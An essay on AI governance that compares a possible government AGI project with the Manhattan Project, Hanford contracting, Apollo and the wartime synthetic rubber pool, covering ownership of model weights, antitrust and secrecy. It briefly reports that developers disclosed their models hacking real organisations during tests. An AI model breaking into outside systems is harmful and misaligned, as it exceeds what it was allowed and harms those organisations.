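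The institute's search for cancer drugs ran into a similar problem. From 1955, officials screened chemicals on three kinds of mouse tumour before trying the promising ones on people. In 1960 the head of the programme said it was "fantastic to expect" three tumours to predict what would work against dozens or hundreds of human diseases. AI researchers likewise test small models to predict how larger ones will behave, or use artificial situations to predict behaviour in real ones. More testing helps only if the tests resemble the situations people care about.

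There are good reasons to expect faster progress on AI than on cancer. Researchers can copy a model exactly, examine all its weights, change one thing and repeat an experiment thousands of times, none of which doctors can do with a patient. More capable models may also help with the research. But developers keep releasing new models, so a finding about one may not hold for the next, whereas human biology barely changed while cancer researchers studied it.

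Some parts of control are already engineering problems. A government could set deadlines for protecting model weights from theft or monitoring what AI agents do, and pay contractors to meet them. Finding out why models develop particular goals is closer to the search for cancer viruses. For that research, Zinder's committee would probably have advised awarding grants competitively to many independent groups, with outside scientists judging the proposals.

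If one project worked on both capability and control under a single deadline, managers who had to show progress would be tempted to favour capability. Spending on capability would produce visible gains every few months, while spending on control might produce nothing measurable for years. Slow cancer research did not make cancer more dangerous, but an AGI project whose control research went slowly would keep producing more capable systems that nobody yet knew how to control.

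## What changes when private firms already lead and sell the product?

In 1942 nobody sold atomic energy, so the American government could arrange the bomb project around its own needs. A government that set out to build AGI today would start behind several companies, and more than a billion people already use AI. It would have to hire, regulate, buy or compete with those companies, and anything that cut their sales would also cut the money they have for research.

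### DuPont's one-dollar contract

The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, but the government had to persuade it first. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* describes how DuPont's staff spent three days in November 1942 reviewing the research at the University of Chicago. The company stressed its inexperience and reported grave difficulties, though no obviously fatal ones. It suggested that the government first compare plutonium with the rival processes, and lent three of the five members of the committee that made the comparison. The government then asked again, and DuPont signed on 21 December.

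Its reluctance is easy to understand. By September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium in total, and Hanford was supposed to make about a pound a day. Each reactor had 1,500 tubes, and the failure of as few as 15 might have disabled it.

A company could hardly quote a fixed price for such a plant, so the government used a cost-plus contract, which covered DuPont's expenses plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont wanted to avoid a repeat of the First World War, when critics had accused it of profiteering. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, DuPont also offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. In return, the government accepted responsibility for all the hazards.

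Other contractors generally took a more normal fee, but they too worked in government-owned, contractor-operated plants, which the state pays for and a private firm builds or runs. At Y-12, for example, the engineering firm Stone & Webster built the plant and Tennessee Eastman operated it, according to the Department of Energy history. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the system after the war. *Economy in Government Contracting* lists some of the Commission's contractors, including the University of California, which ran the weapons laboratories, and DuPont, which had returned to run a new plutonium plant in South Carolina.

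At Hanford the government supplied the money, the land, the uranium and the basic process, which Chicago's scientists had worked out with public funds. DuPont contributed its experience of turning laboratory processes into factories. That experience mattered in September 1944, when the first reactor shut down because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing too many neutrons. DuPont's engineers had insisted on about 500 more tubes than the physicists thought necessary, and loading those with uranium solved the problem.

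A government could offer AI developers money, land and power on similar terms, but it has no process to hand over. The developers have both the science and the engineering, so they would negotiate from a much stronger position than DuPont did.

### How Apollo's contracts differed

By the time of Apollo, contracting was the government's normal way of doing research. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962) found that federal R&D spending had grown from $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion. Organisations outside the federal government did over 80% of the work.

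Apollo's contractors expected a profit. Many started on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which pay the same fee whatever the work costs and so give a company little reason to save money. NASA later made more use of incentive contracts. GAO's *Incentive Provisions of Saturn V Stage Contracts*, an audit for Congress, examined the ones for the Moon rocket. In a simple incentive contract, the two sides agree on a target cost and share any difference:

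fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

Suppose the target cost is $100 million, the target fee is $7 million and the contractor's share of any overrun or saving is 20%. If the work costs $120 million, the fee falls to $3 million. If it costs $90 million, the fee rises to $9 million. An agency can add rewards for meeting a deadline or a performance standard, since a company that thinks only about cost may skimp on quality.

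An incentive contract needs a target that both sides can estimate and check. Such a contract would suit a data centre or a system for protecting model weights, but it would work badly for AGI. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as AGI, and a developer paid by test score would have good reason to train its model for the test.

### One customer or many

Neither bombs nor Moon rockets had a private market. DuPont had plenty of other business to return to, and its work at Hanford didn't compete with that business. So the government could decide what to build, how many to make and who could have one, without taking a product away from anyone.

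This is the main reason innovation scholars distrust the two analogies. In the 2000s, campaigners called for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme on climate change. Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) explain why that was a mistake in *Technology policy and global warming*. (Nelson is the economist who wrote *The Moon and the Ghetto*.) Like Stine, they stress that the government was the only customer for both projects, whereas clean energy has to draw millions of buyers worldwide away from technologies they already know.

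Early versions of a new technology are usually expensive and unreliable. They improve partly because people use them, find faults and tell the makers, which Mowery and colleagues call learning in use. A central project that delivers a finished design to one customer gets little of this feedback. Wide use also creates losers, such as fossil fuel companies, who can fight the policy for decades. Foray (2012) likewise rejects the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models for new research programmes of this kind.

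This argument only partly applies to AI. Governments may have to subsidise clean energy because the price of fossil fuel leaves out the damage it does, but people are already buying AI without encouragement. However, the price of an AI subscription also leaves out the harm a model might do to people who never bought it, so developers may take more risk than the public would want. The usual remedies are taxes, liability and regulation, none of which requires a government to build AI itself.

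### Who holds the money, weights, chips and staff?

In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million. The company filed in October to sell shares to the public, but the buyers will have almost no control. A trust whose members may not directly own the company's stock elects most of the board, and a single share held by the founders' joint company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

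Different parties control the other things an AGI project would need. Each developer holds the weights of its own models. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the chips and rent them out. Staff can resign, and California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

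Groves could take over the research because universities had done it with government money and it had no paying customers. An official who took control of one AI developer today would get its model weights, but would still need the cooperation of the data center's owner to run them and of the researchers to improve them.

### What it would cost to stop selling

AI and nuclear energy are both dual-use technologies, with civilian and military uses, but the two uses are easier to separate for nuclear energy. Most power stations use uranium with 3–5% uranium-235, and a bomb needs far more, so an inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it. A model that finds security flaws for a company to fix can also find them for an attacker. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but both uses rely on the same weights.

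AI is also becoming a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy and changes how other things are made. A government that reserved it for defence would take it away from hospitals, schools, software firms and everyone else who had started to rely on it.

A government that stopped a developer from selling its product would also take away the income that pays for the research. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales are $68 billion a year, about half of what the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be in 2026. The government wouldn't have to replace all of that, because a company without customers needs fewer chips and salespeople. But if serving customers accounts for half of Anthropic's costs, which were about $70 billion a year at the same rate, taxpayers would still have to pay $35 billion a year for one developer. That is seven times what federal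 agencies had committed to the whole Genesis Mission by July 2026.

Existing debts and contracts would make a government takeover harder. In its filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A government that took over the company and closed its business would have to honour those contracts or pay to get out of them.

A less drastic policy would keep the strongest models for government use and let the companies sell weaker ones. That might preserve much of the revenue, at least for a while. But customers would gradually switch to foreign or open-weight models if those caught up, and the developers would learn less about how their best models fail in ordinary use.

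### Why Aschenbrenner expects a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that private companies are good at building products but still expects the government to take charge. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also considers it the least bad choice.

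He starts from the belief that superintelligence would decide wars. He thinks officials will realise this after a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, and will then refuse to leave the technology with startups, for much the same reason they wouldn't let a company own nuclear weapons. Private firms make parts for American warheads but are never allowed to possess a complete one.

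Spying is central to his case. He doubts that a private company could protect its weights if stealing them became the Chinese intelligence services' top priority. Protecting them would take intrusive staff vetting, guarded data centres and help from American intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which followed a year of research into how a national project might work, concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer already. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but the worry doesn't depend on it, because China would need to steal only one copy of the best model's weights.

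Aschenbrenner also thinks competition will make companies careless. A developer that delays training for three months to investigate a warning sign may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. If the Western developers were one project, it could give up some of its lead to work on safety. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, and he notes how slowly the US government started on the bomb. Fermi waited months for his first $6,000, and American officials at first ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible.

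His project would look less like Los Alamos than people often assume. He expects the developers, cloud companies and government to form a joint venture, perhaps on terms like the Pentagon's with the aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, which antitrust law would have to allow. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and companies would sell civilian versions once the danger had passed. He cites Boeing as a precedent, since it built bombers for the Air Force before using the technology in the 707 airliner.

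By December 2026, much of this had happened, except for the government's part. Companies had built at roughly the scale he foresaw, models were writing software, and several developers had disclosed that their models hacked real organisations during tests. But the developers had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and President Trump had responded to public alarm with a voluntary agreement.

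This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because his dates haven't passed and he expected the change to be sudden. He compares it to March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from largely ignoring Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it. But he assumed Congress would have to pay for the chips and power. Private investors have paid instead, so the government has one less reason to step in, and if it does, it will have to deal with many more owners.

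### Why most military technologies stayed private

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024. He accepted that AI would become extremely capable and matter greatly to the military, but denied that a government takeover follows. Electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet are all essential to modern war, yet the US government never ran a Manhattan Project for any of them. It buys them from private firms and is often not the largest customer.

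Tabarrok thinks this works because a state can keep a weapon secret by guarding only the last few steps of making it. A stealth bomber takes a lot of electricity and metal to build, but an enemy who knows how to produce both still can't build the bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of their supply chain. If AI is like electricity, which is useful only when combined with other tools and information, an army could buy ordinary models and keep its own plans and data secret.

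The history supports his argument, but his account of AI is now less accurate. He relied on the fact that models at the time could do little without extra software. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of one set of real programming problems, while a product that wrapped a model in such software solved 14–23%. Developers now train the models themselves to plan and use tools. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were general-purpose, and no army had added a secret final step. A government that guarded only its own applications would leave anyone who has the model able to break into such systems.

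Even so, the state doesn't have to own a dangerous product. Private companies make explosives under licence, and the government decides who may buy them. Tabarrok's examples are good evidence against the claim that military importance leads to public ownership, but weaker evidence that a government can treat AI as an ordinary purchase.

The early computer industry shows how much a government can achieve as a customer. Mowery and colleagues describe how American military agencies paid high prices for the first semiconductors and computers, which gave new firms a market while their products were still too expensive for most civilians. Several agencies funded research, so no single office could commit the country to one design. The armed forces often insisted on a second supplier for important parts, which forced companies to share know-how. By the late 1950s civilian sales were growing quickly,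 and the military share later shrank.

By contrast, AI developers built a civilian market first, and the armed forces became one more customer later. A government can ask almost anything of a company when it accounts for most of the company's sales, but the company can afford to refuse when the government accounts for only a small part.

### Private power over a public danger

In *AI is not the new "Manhattan Project"*, a *Financial Times* column that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that the real difference lies in political economy, meaning who owns and pays for the technology and what they want from it. He thinks the nuclear analogy makes the present look more dignified than it is. The Manhattan Project was a model of industrial policy run by state experts. AI came out of search engines and advertising, after decades in which research spending had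 moved from governments to companies. Technology firms first paid for it from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as costs rose.

Because private firms lead AGI development, the main actors are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest. Oppenheimer had his own motives, but he had no financial stake in the bomb. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, many people suspect them of trying to protect their market position.

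Tooze acknowledges that public money doesn't remove such conflicts. He notes that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, and that the contractors who received much of it worked to keep Washington alarmed. DuPont's one-dollar fee was an exception that depended on the war and on the company's fear for its reputation. A government AGI project with trillions to spend would attract lobbyists too.

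Gibbons, who is otherwise critical of the nuclear analogy, finds it useful for thinking about who decides. The American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and many Americans are uncomfortable with that. The heads of AI companies also decide as individuals whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people, though no voter chose them. The harm would come later and less directly than with a nuclear strike, for example when a criminal used the model to attack a power grid.

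The comparison is limited because a missile launch is irreversible, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. Releasing a model's weights is closer to a launch, because nobody can recall the copies.

Aschenbrenner would put the decision inside the government, where courts, elections and laws have long restrained the use of force. By contrast, he says, the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. But moving the decision from a chief executive to a president wouldn't by itself answer Gibbons's worry, because one person would still decide. Requiring an independent body's approval for each release would address that worry more directly, whether the developer was public or private.

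### From promises to ownership

A government doesn't have to choose between leaving the companies alone and taking them over. Its main options, in order of how much they change ownership, are:

| Option | What the government gets | Who owns the model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Promises | The developer |
| Buying AI services | Use of the product | The developer |
| Conditions on contracts | Use of the product on stricter terms | Usually the developer |
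| Defense Production Act | Priority for its orders | The developer |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits and perhaps some votes | The developer, which the state partly owns |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated project | Control of the sites and the results | The government |
| Nationalisation | The whole company | The government |

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities belongs in the first row. Trump and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026, with Greg Brockman signing for OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which own a large share of the chips, were not among the signatories. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers:

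- Each company adopts controls on its frontier models.
- It monitors internally whether those controls are working.
- An independent outside auditor checks them as well.
- A committee of the company's board reviews the auditors' reports.

The agreement leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. He told reporters that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

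In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball takes the agreement as a sign that the United States will stick with self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes that but concedes that it leaves important questions open. Critics interviewed by the Associated Press wanted legal liability and regulation instead, and the AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps. Outside audits could still be a real improvement if the auditors see enough and can publish what they find. But a company can still release a model over its auditor's objections, so the agreement does little to limit the power that worries Gibbons.

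Developers have kept making such promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others agreed in December to ten principles drawn up after a meeting with King Charles III.

Buying gives the government more leverage, because it can stop paying. Through its contracts it could require a developer to meet security standards, share safety research or admit inspectors, much as the armed forces once required chipmakers to help a second supplier. But this leverage depends on the size of the contract, and a developer with $68 billion a year in sales can give up a small one.

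A priority rating under the Defense Production Act would put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders without making it an owner. It is unclear whether the Act could also force a company to train a model it considered unsafe, or to hand over its weights.

Supporters of equity stakes argue that the public should share in the profits of a technology whose risks it bears. A recent precedent is the government's August 2025 agreement to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, in which it promised to vote with the company's board on most matters. A similar stake in Anthropic would bring in money if the company did well, but it would give the government almost no say, because the trust and the founders hold the votes. A stake could also weaken oversight, since a strict safety rule would cost the Treasury money.

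A government-owned, contractor-operated project would come closest to the arrangement at Hanford. The government would pay for a data centre, own the models trained there and hire a developer to do the work. The developer could keep selling its other models, so the government wouldn't have to replace that revenue. But unlike DuPont, which ran Hanford and had no plutonium business of its own, the developer would be tempted to keep its best researchers and ideas for its own products, and the government would have to make sure it didn't.

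Full nationalisation would end that conflict, but a president probably couldn't order it alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners for property it takes. After paying, it would own the weights and offices but still have to persuade the researchers to stay.

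## Is the wartime synthetic rubber programme a better model for coordinating rival firms?

During the Second World War, the American government persuaded oil, chemical and tyre companies to share patents and run a new synthetic rubber industry at public expense. In some ways this programme resembles AI development more closely than the atomic bomb project does, because the companies were rivals, already had most of the know-how, and expected to own the industry afterwards. They made enormous amounts of synthetic rubber, but most scholars who have studied their shared research think that the research achieved little.

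### The loss of natural rubber

According to Field's *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (2026), the United States lost 97% of its natural rubber supply after Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled nearly all the plantations of Southeast Asia. About 70% of the country's rubber went into tyres, which couldn't be made from anything else. The national stockpile peaked in April at 634,000 long tons (a long ton is slightly more than a metric ton), less than the 781,000 Americans had used in 1941. That year they had made only 231 tons of the main synthetic substitute.

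Officials had anticipated the danger, and in August 1940 a government committee recommended building plants that could make 100,000 tons a year, at a cost of about $100 million. The decision fell to Jesse Jones, a Texas businessman who controlled the government's main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. According to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*, Jones first cut the plan to 40,000 tons without any technical analysis, then to four pilot plants of 2,500 tons each. He returned to 40,000 tons in May 1941 under pressure from war production officials.

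### How the companies came to share patents

The German chemical combine IG Farben developed the rubber, Buna S, in 1929 from the chemicals butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey had agreed in the 1920s to exchange oil-related research with IG Farben, and so acquired a share in the rubber processes. When war broke out in September 1939, the two companies divided their joint patents, and Standard took the rights for the United States and the British and French empires.

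*Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee on patents, gives the fullest account of what followed. The government worked through the Rubber Reserve Company, which it had set up in 1940 to stockpile natural rubber. On 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard and the four largest tyre makers (Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and US Rubber) agreed to license their Buna S patents without royalties and to exchange technical information through a committee. Rubber Reserve could pass the information to other companies that shared theirs in return. Further agreements in 1942 covered butadiene, styrene and the recipes for turning raw rubber into tyres.

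Antitrust law helped open up these patents. The Justice Department accused Standard of holding back synthetic rubber in America to protect its arrangement with IG Farben. In March 1942 Standard settled without admitting guilt. It paid a small fine and agreed to license its patents for free for the rest of the war. The government also seized the patents it considered German property. Standard disputed the seizure, but in 1943 it gave Rubber Reserve a free licence for the life of the patents.

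Thurman Arnold, who ran the department's antitrust division, still suspected that former partners of IG Farben were steering the programme for their own benefit. Solo read the same record and found no conspiracy. In his account, the big companies dominated the programme because they had created it when no government agency could.

### Should butadiene come from oil or grain?

Butadiene was the bottleneck, and chemists could make it from oil or from alcohol. Russia had made it from alcohol for years, while the American oil processes had hardly been used outside the laboratory. Even so, in April 1942 nearly all of the planned 700,000 tons of rubber depended on oil and natural gas. Standard and the tyre companies preferred oil because it would be cheaper after the war.

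Senators from farm states wanted to use surplus grain and idle whisky distilleries to make alcohol for the programme. Officials replied that alcohol was scarce, but in May, under questioning from a Senate committee, they discovered that the country could make 540 million gallons a year, not 280 million. They then switched 220,000 tons of the programme to alcohol. That month the distinguished chemist Chaim Weizmann offered another grain-based process. Government advisers dismissed it, and Solo found no sign that anybody had evaluated it properly.

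In July Congress voted to create an independent agency to make rubber from farm products. President Roosevelt vetoed the bill and asked three men to review the whole programme: the financier Bernard Baruch, James Conant, who had argued for keeping every route to the bomb open, and Karl Compton, the president of MIT. In their September report, they criticised Rubber Reserve for relying on one part-time technical adviser and on committees drawn from industry. They called for a rubber director with a proper technical staff, but kept the processes already chosen because changing them would cause delay. Roosevelt gave the job to William Jeffers, a railway president.

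The senators turned out to be right that alcohol was useful during the war. Oil-based butadiene competed with aviation fuel for the same raw materials, equipment and engineers. In 1943 alcohol supplied 82% of the butadiene, and some alcohol plants later ran at twice their planned capacity. But butadiene made from alcohol cost about four times as much as butadiene made from oil, and by 1948 American rubber makers used only the oil-based kind, as the oil companies had expected.

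Having both routes therefore proved useful, as it did for the bomb, but the companies would not have arranged this by themselves. They could judge whether a process would work and make money, but nobody had asked them to weigh the need for rubber against the need for aviation fuel, and Rubber Reserve lacked the staff to do it.

### Fifty-one plants

The government paid for 51 plants, including 15 that made the finished rubber, GR-S (government rubber-styrene). The four big tyre makers ran three GR-S plants each, and three smaller operators ran one each. They leased the plants for a dollar a year, and the government reimbursed their production costs. NIST, the federal measurement institute, helped standardise the tests from 1943 and says all 15 plants had to meet the same specification. A tyre factory could therefore use rubber from any of them.

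The output figures come from Streb, in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?*:

| Year | GR-S output, metric tons | As a share of all rubber used in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 231 | 0.02% |
| 1942 | 3,781 | 0.6% |
| 1943 | 185,175 | 23% |
| 1944 | 680,992 | 70% |
| 1945 | 730,914 | 69% |

American Affairs puts 1945 production at more than a million tons. That seems too high even with the other synthetic rubbers included, because the United States used only about 1.06 million tons of rubber of all kinds that year.

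The programme cost about as much as the atomic bomb only if one counts running costs. Building the plants cost about $700 million, a third of what the Manhattan Project cost. Field adds two years of running costs at $2 million a day and gets about $2.2 billion, roughly the same as the bomb. The government could sell the rubber, so its net cost was lower. Field also estimates that the government could have bought and stored the same amount of natural rubber before the war for about $780 million.

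American Affairs calls the programme a triumph, and production did rise from 231 tons to more than 700,000 in four years, but the increase came late. Baruch's committee had treated 1943 as the critical year and asked for 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all types that year, but the plants made 217,000. Solo thinks the country escaped disaster only because the Allies put off invading France until 1944. Synthetic rubber also had to be blended with natural rubber for most uses, and heavy truck and aircraft tyres still needed natural rubber. Stocks of synthetic rubber piled up in 1944 while natural rubber nearly ran out.

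### Why the shared research disappointed

Solo judges the research more harshly. By 1952 the government had spent about $41 million on it, mostly through contracts with companies and universities. But the two most important advances after the war came from companies that had no government research contract at the time.

One was "cold rubber", which wears better because the ingredients react at a lower temperature. Goodrich held nine patents on it before the war and put them all into the pool. Wartime officials passed it over because refrigeration equipment was scarce, and tyre makers didn't want to change their methods again. Goodrich's researchers told Solo that they didn't pursue it after the war because their government contract gave them no way to profit from it. Phillips Petroleum, which had no such contract, took up German reports on the method and had a working process by 1949.

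The other advance was to make the rubber go further by mixing in cheap mineral oil, which lowered the cost of raw materials by perhaps 20%. Emmett Pfau, a chemist at Goodrich, had the idea but could not interest the company, so he took it to General Tire. General ran a government plant, but using the process there would have required General to disclose it. General instead developed the process in Canada with a state company called Polymer.

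Solo blames the payment rules for discouraging companies from improving their products and processes. GR-S, the programme's main synthetic rubber, was free of royalties, so no company could earn more by inventing a better version. Makers of butadiene, one of its ingredients, received their costs, an operating fee and a royalty of one-eighth of a cent a pound, but they had to share the royalty with any company whose process they used. A plant making 100 million pounds a year would earn $125,000 in royalties. If its operator switched to a rival's process that saved one cent a pound, the government would save $1 million a year, but the operator could lose all its royalties.

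The few large firms on the committee exchanged information well enough. Outsiders had to go through the part-time adviser and could request only data they already knew existed.

Streb compares the American programme with IG Farben's. During the war the Germans developed cold rubber and oil extension in the laboratory, while American research stagnated. Production costs at IG Farben's main plant fell 36% in five years, whereas Streb estimates that American costs would hardly have changed without the switch from alcohol to oil. He attributes the difference to incentives, because IG Farben could keep its inventions and sold at prices fixed in advance.

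Streb's work supports Solo less than it appears to, because Streb relies on Solo for the details of American research and because IG Farben had started years earlier. Streb also leaves open how far forced labour, including that of concentration camp prisoners, lowered German costs.

The historian Peter Morris (2017) reaches a similar verdict in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, which follows the research from 1942 to 1956. He concludes that the research was ultimately a failure and argues that vigorous competition is the best way to stimulate innovation. He thinks government programmes can improve existing products but are much worse at creating new ones.

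Solo and Morris differ on the remedy. Solo thought government research could succeed, and pointed to aircraft and atomic weapons as examples. He wanted a director with real technical knowledge who would answer for the results, which Rubber Reserve never had, so on his account a better-run pool might have worked. If Morris is right, a government that wants inventions should instead keep the companies competing.

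New chemistry explains part of the timing in Solo's best-known example. Six months after the government sold the plants in 1955, Goodyear, Goodrich and Firestone each announced a synthetic rubber much like natural rubber, which the programme had sought from the beginning. Solo implies that the return of competition had made the firms more inventive. But the German chemist Karl Ziegler had discovered a new family of catalysts in 1953, and Goodrich used one.

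A defender of the pool could add that its purpose in 1942 was to produce rubber. The agreements let companies start work without months of haggling over patents, which Solo counts as a benefit. Buna S was already a proven product, and settling on one version of it was probably the quickest way to get tyres.

### Selling the plants back

The government always meant to return the industry to private hands, but doing so took ten years. In 1946 too few companies wanted the main plants, and the Korean War interrupted a later plan. Congress also ended the GR-S exchange agreement in 1946, and companies began private research whose results they could keep for themselves until the sale.

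Congress passed a law to sell the plants in 1953, and a three-member commission received offers from 35 bidders. The 1955 sale covered about 690,000 tons of annual GR-S capacity. The commission estimated that the price was about 99% of the plants' replacement cost after depreciation.

Each GR-S plant except the one in Los Angeles drew only one bid, from the company or companies already running it. Operators had built their own patented methods into the government's plants, so anyone else who bought one might owe royalties to the previous operator. Standard alone listed 163 patents on butyl, another synthetic rubber. The government gave bidders a thick brochure of patent agreements but declined to interpret them. Solo could not rule out that the companies had agreed not to bid against each other, but he had no proof.

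Canada avoided some of this. When the government found no buyer for its rubber plant, it turned the plant into Polymer, a company that ran its own facilities and had to make a profit. Solo suggested that the United States could have done the same with some of its plants and then sold shares to the public. An investor can buy shares without knowing how to make rubber, so the operators would have had less of an advantage.

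### What AI developers could pool

AI developers are rivals with private know-how, as the rubber companies were, but they would give up more by sharing it. Tyre companies bought rubber to make tyres, so even if they all got the same rubber, one could still beat the others with a better tyre. A frontier developer's product is the model itself, so pooling its best training methods would give away what its customers pay for.

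The rubber companies also had a finished product to copy. German factories had been making Buna S in bulk since 1939, and inspectors could test a sample against a specification. A pool of AI developers could reproduce today's models in the same way, but they would have no existing AGI to copy and no agreed test for one. A project to build AGI would need inventions, which the rubber pool was worst at producing.

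The closest equivalent to rubber in AI is anything that every developer needs but none sells as its main product, such as protection against theft, methods for detecting dangerous behaviour, or electricity. Chips are a less certain case because Google designs its own and rents them to others.

AI developers already cooperate on safety without having to reveal how they train their best models. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI's 2018 charter goes much further. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first, though no developer has yet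 had to keep such a promise.

The government could also help standardise tests for AI, as NIST did for rubber. In 2024, NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine new models before their release. Common tests would let a government compare developers without making them share their methods, though AI tests would be harder to write than rubber tests.

If a government did pool research as well, it would have to avoid Rubber Reserve's payment rules. It could pay a developer more when other companies adopt its method, and let any company that switches to a better method keep part of the saving. It would also need its own researchers to judge the quality of contributions. Otherwise companies could hand over second-rate ideas and keep the better ones for later, especially if they knew when the project would end.

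An AI project would be easier to return to private hands in one way, because every participant could have a copy of the model weights, whereas only one company could own each rubber plant. But each extra copy would increase the risk of theft, and the government might not want any company to sell a very dangerous model. The company that had run the project would also keep an advantage, because its staff would know how to improve the model and its own software might be built into the system. A government could reduce that advantage by settling the rights to the software before work began. Rubber Reserve failed to settle comparable rights in advance.

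### Would antitrust law allow it?

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most joint research case by case, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. A 1984 federal law confirmed this approach for research ventures and reduced the damages that members who notify the government can face. Companies should therefore be able to share a newly discovered way to break a model's safeguards at fairly low legal risk, provided they don't discuss prices or release plans at the same meeting.

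Patent pools can still expose companies to antitrust suits. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a patent-sharing agreement to delay pollution-control equipment. The car makers settled and gave up the agreement. The worry, much like Solo's about rubber, was that a company that must share every improvement has less reason to make one.

An agreement to slow down is riskier. Pachocki's proposal that developers stay above a certain perplexity, for example, would have competitors jointly hold back better products, which looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output. A safety justification might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned its engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban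 by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. A developer can still pause alone, and developers may lobby together for a law that limits all of them.

Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can also approve voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate deliveries of protective equipment during the Covid pandemic.

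That procedure could probably cover shared security work. It is less clear that it could cover a slowdown, because the slowdown would have to count as necessary for national defence, and many officials think defence requires going faster. Approval would not bind foreign developers or protect American ones from competition law in Europe. Congress could remove the domestic doubt by legislating the slowdown, since companies can obey a law without making an agreement with each other.

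## Could AI research be kept secret as nuclear knowledge was?

A research pool lets more people learn each company's secrets, and a government that built AGI to stay ahead of other countries would want to keep some of those secrets within its borders. The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Germany, Japan and the American public, but Soviet spies got a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before its first test. AI would be harder to hide, because researchers published its basic methods years ago and several companies already use them. A government might still be able to protect model weights and the newest training methods, though probably for months rather than years.

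### How the bomb project kept its secrets

Physicists began withholding results before the government asked them to. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and by 1940 American journals were holding papers back. One withheld result was Fermi's finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. German physicists tested less pure graphite, decided it wouldn't work in a reactor, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered here, because the Germans may also have thought pure graphite too expensive. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, took this as a sign of secret work, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

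Groves relied on compartmentalisation, telling each worker only what the job required. Most of the people who operated Y-12 watched dials and turned knobs without knowing they were enriching uranium. Oppenheimer won a partial exception for Los Alamos, where the scientists could discuss the whole problem at a weekly meeting.

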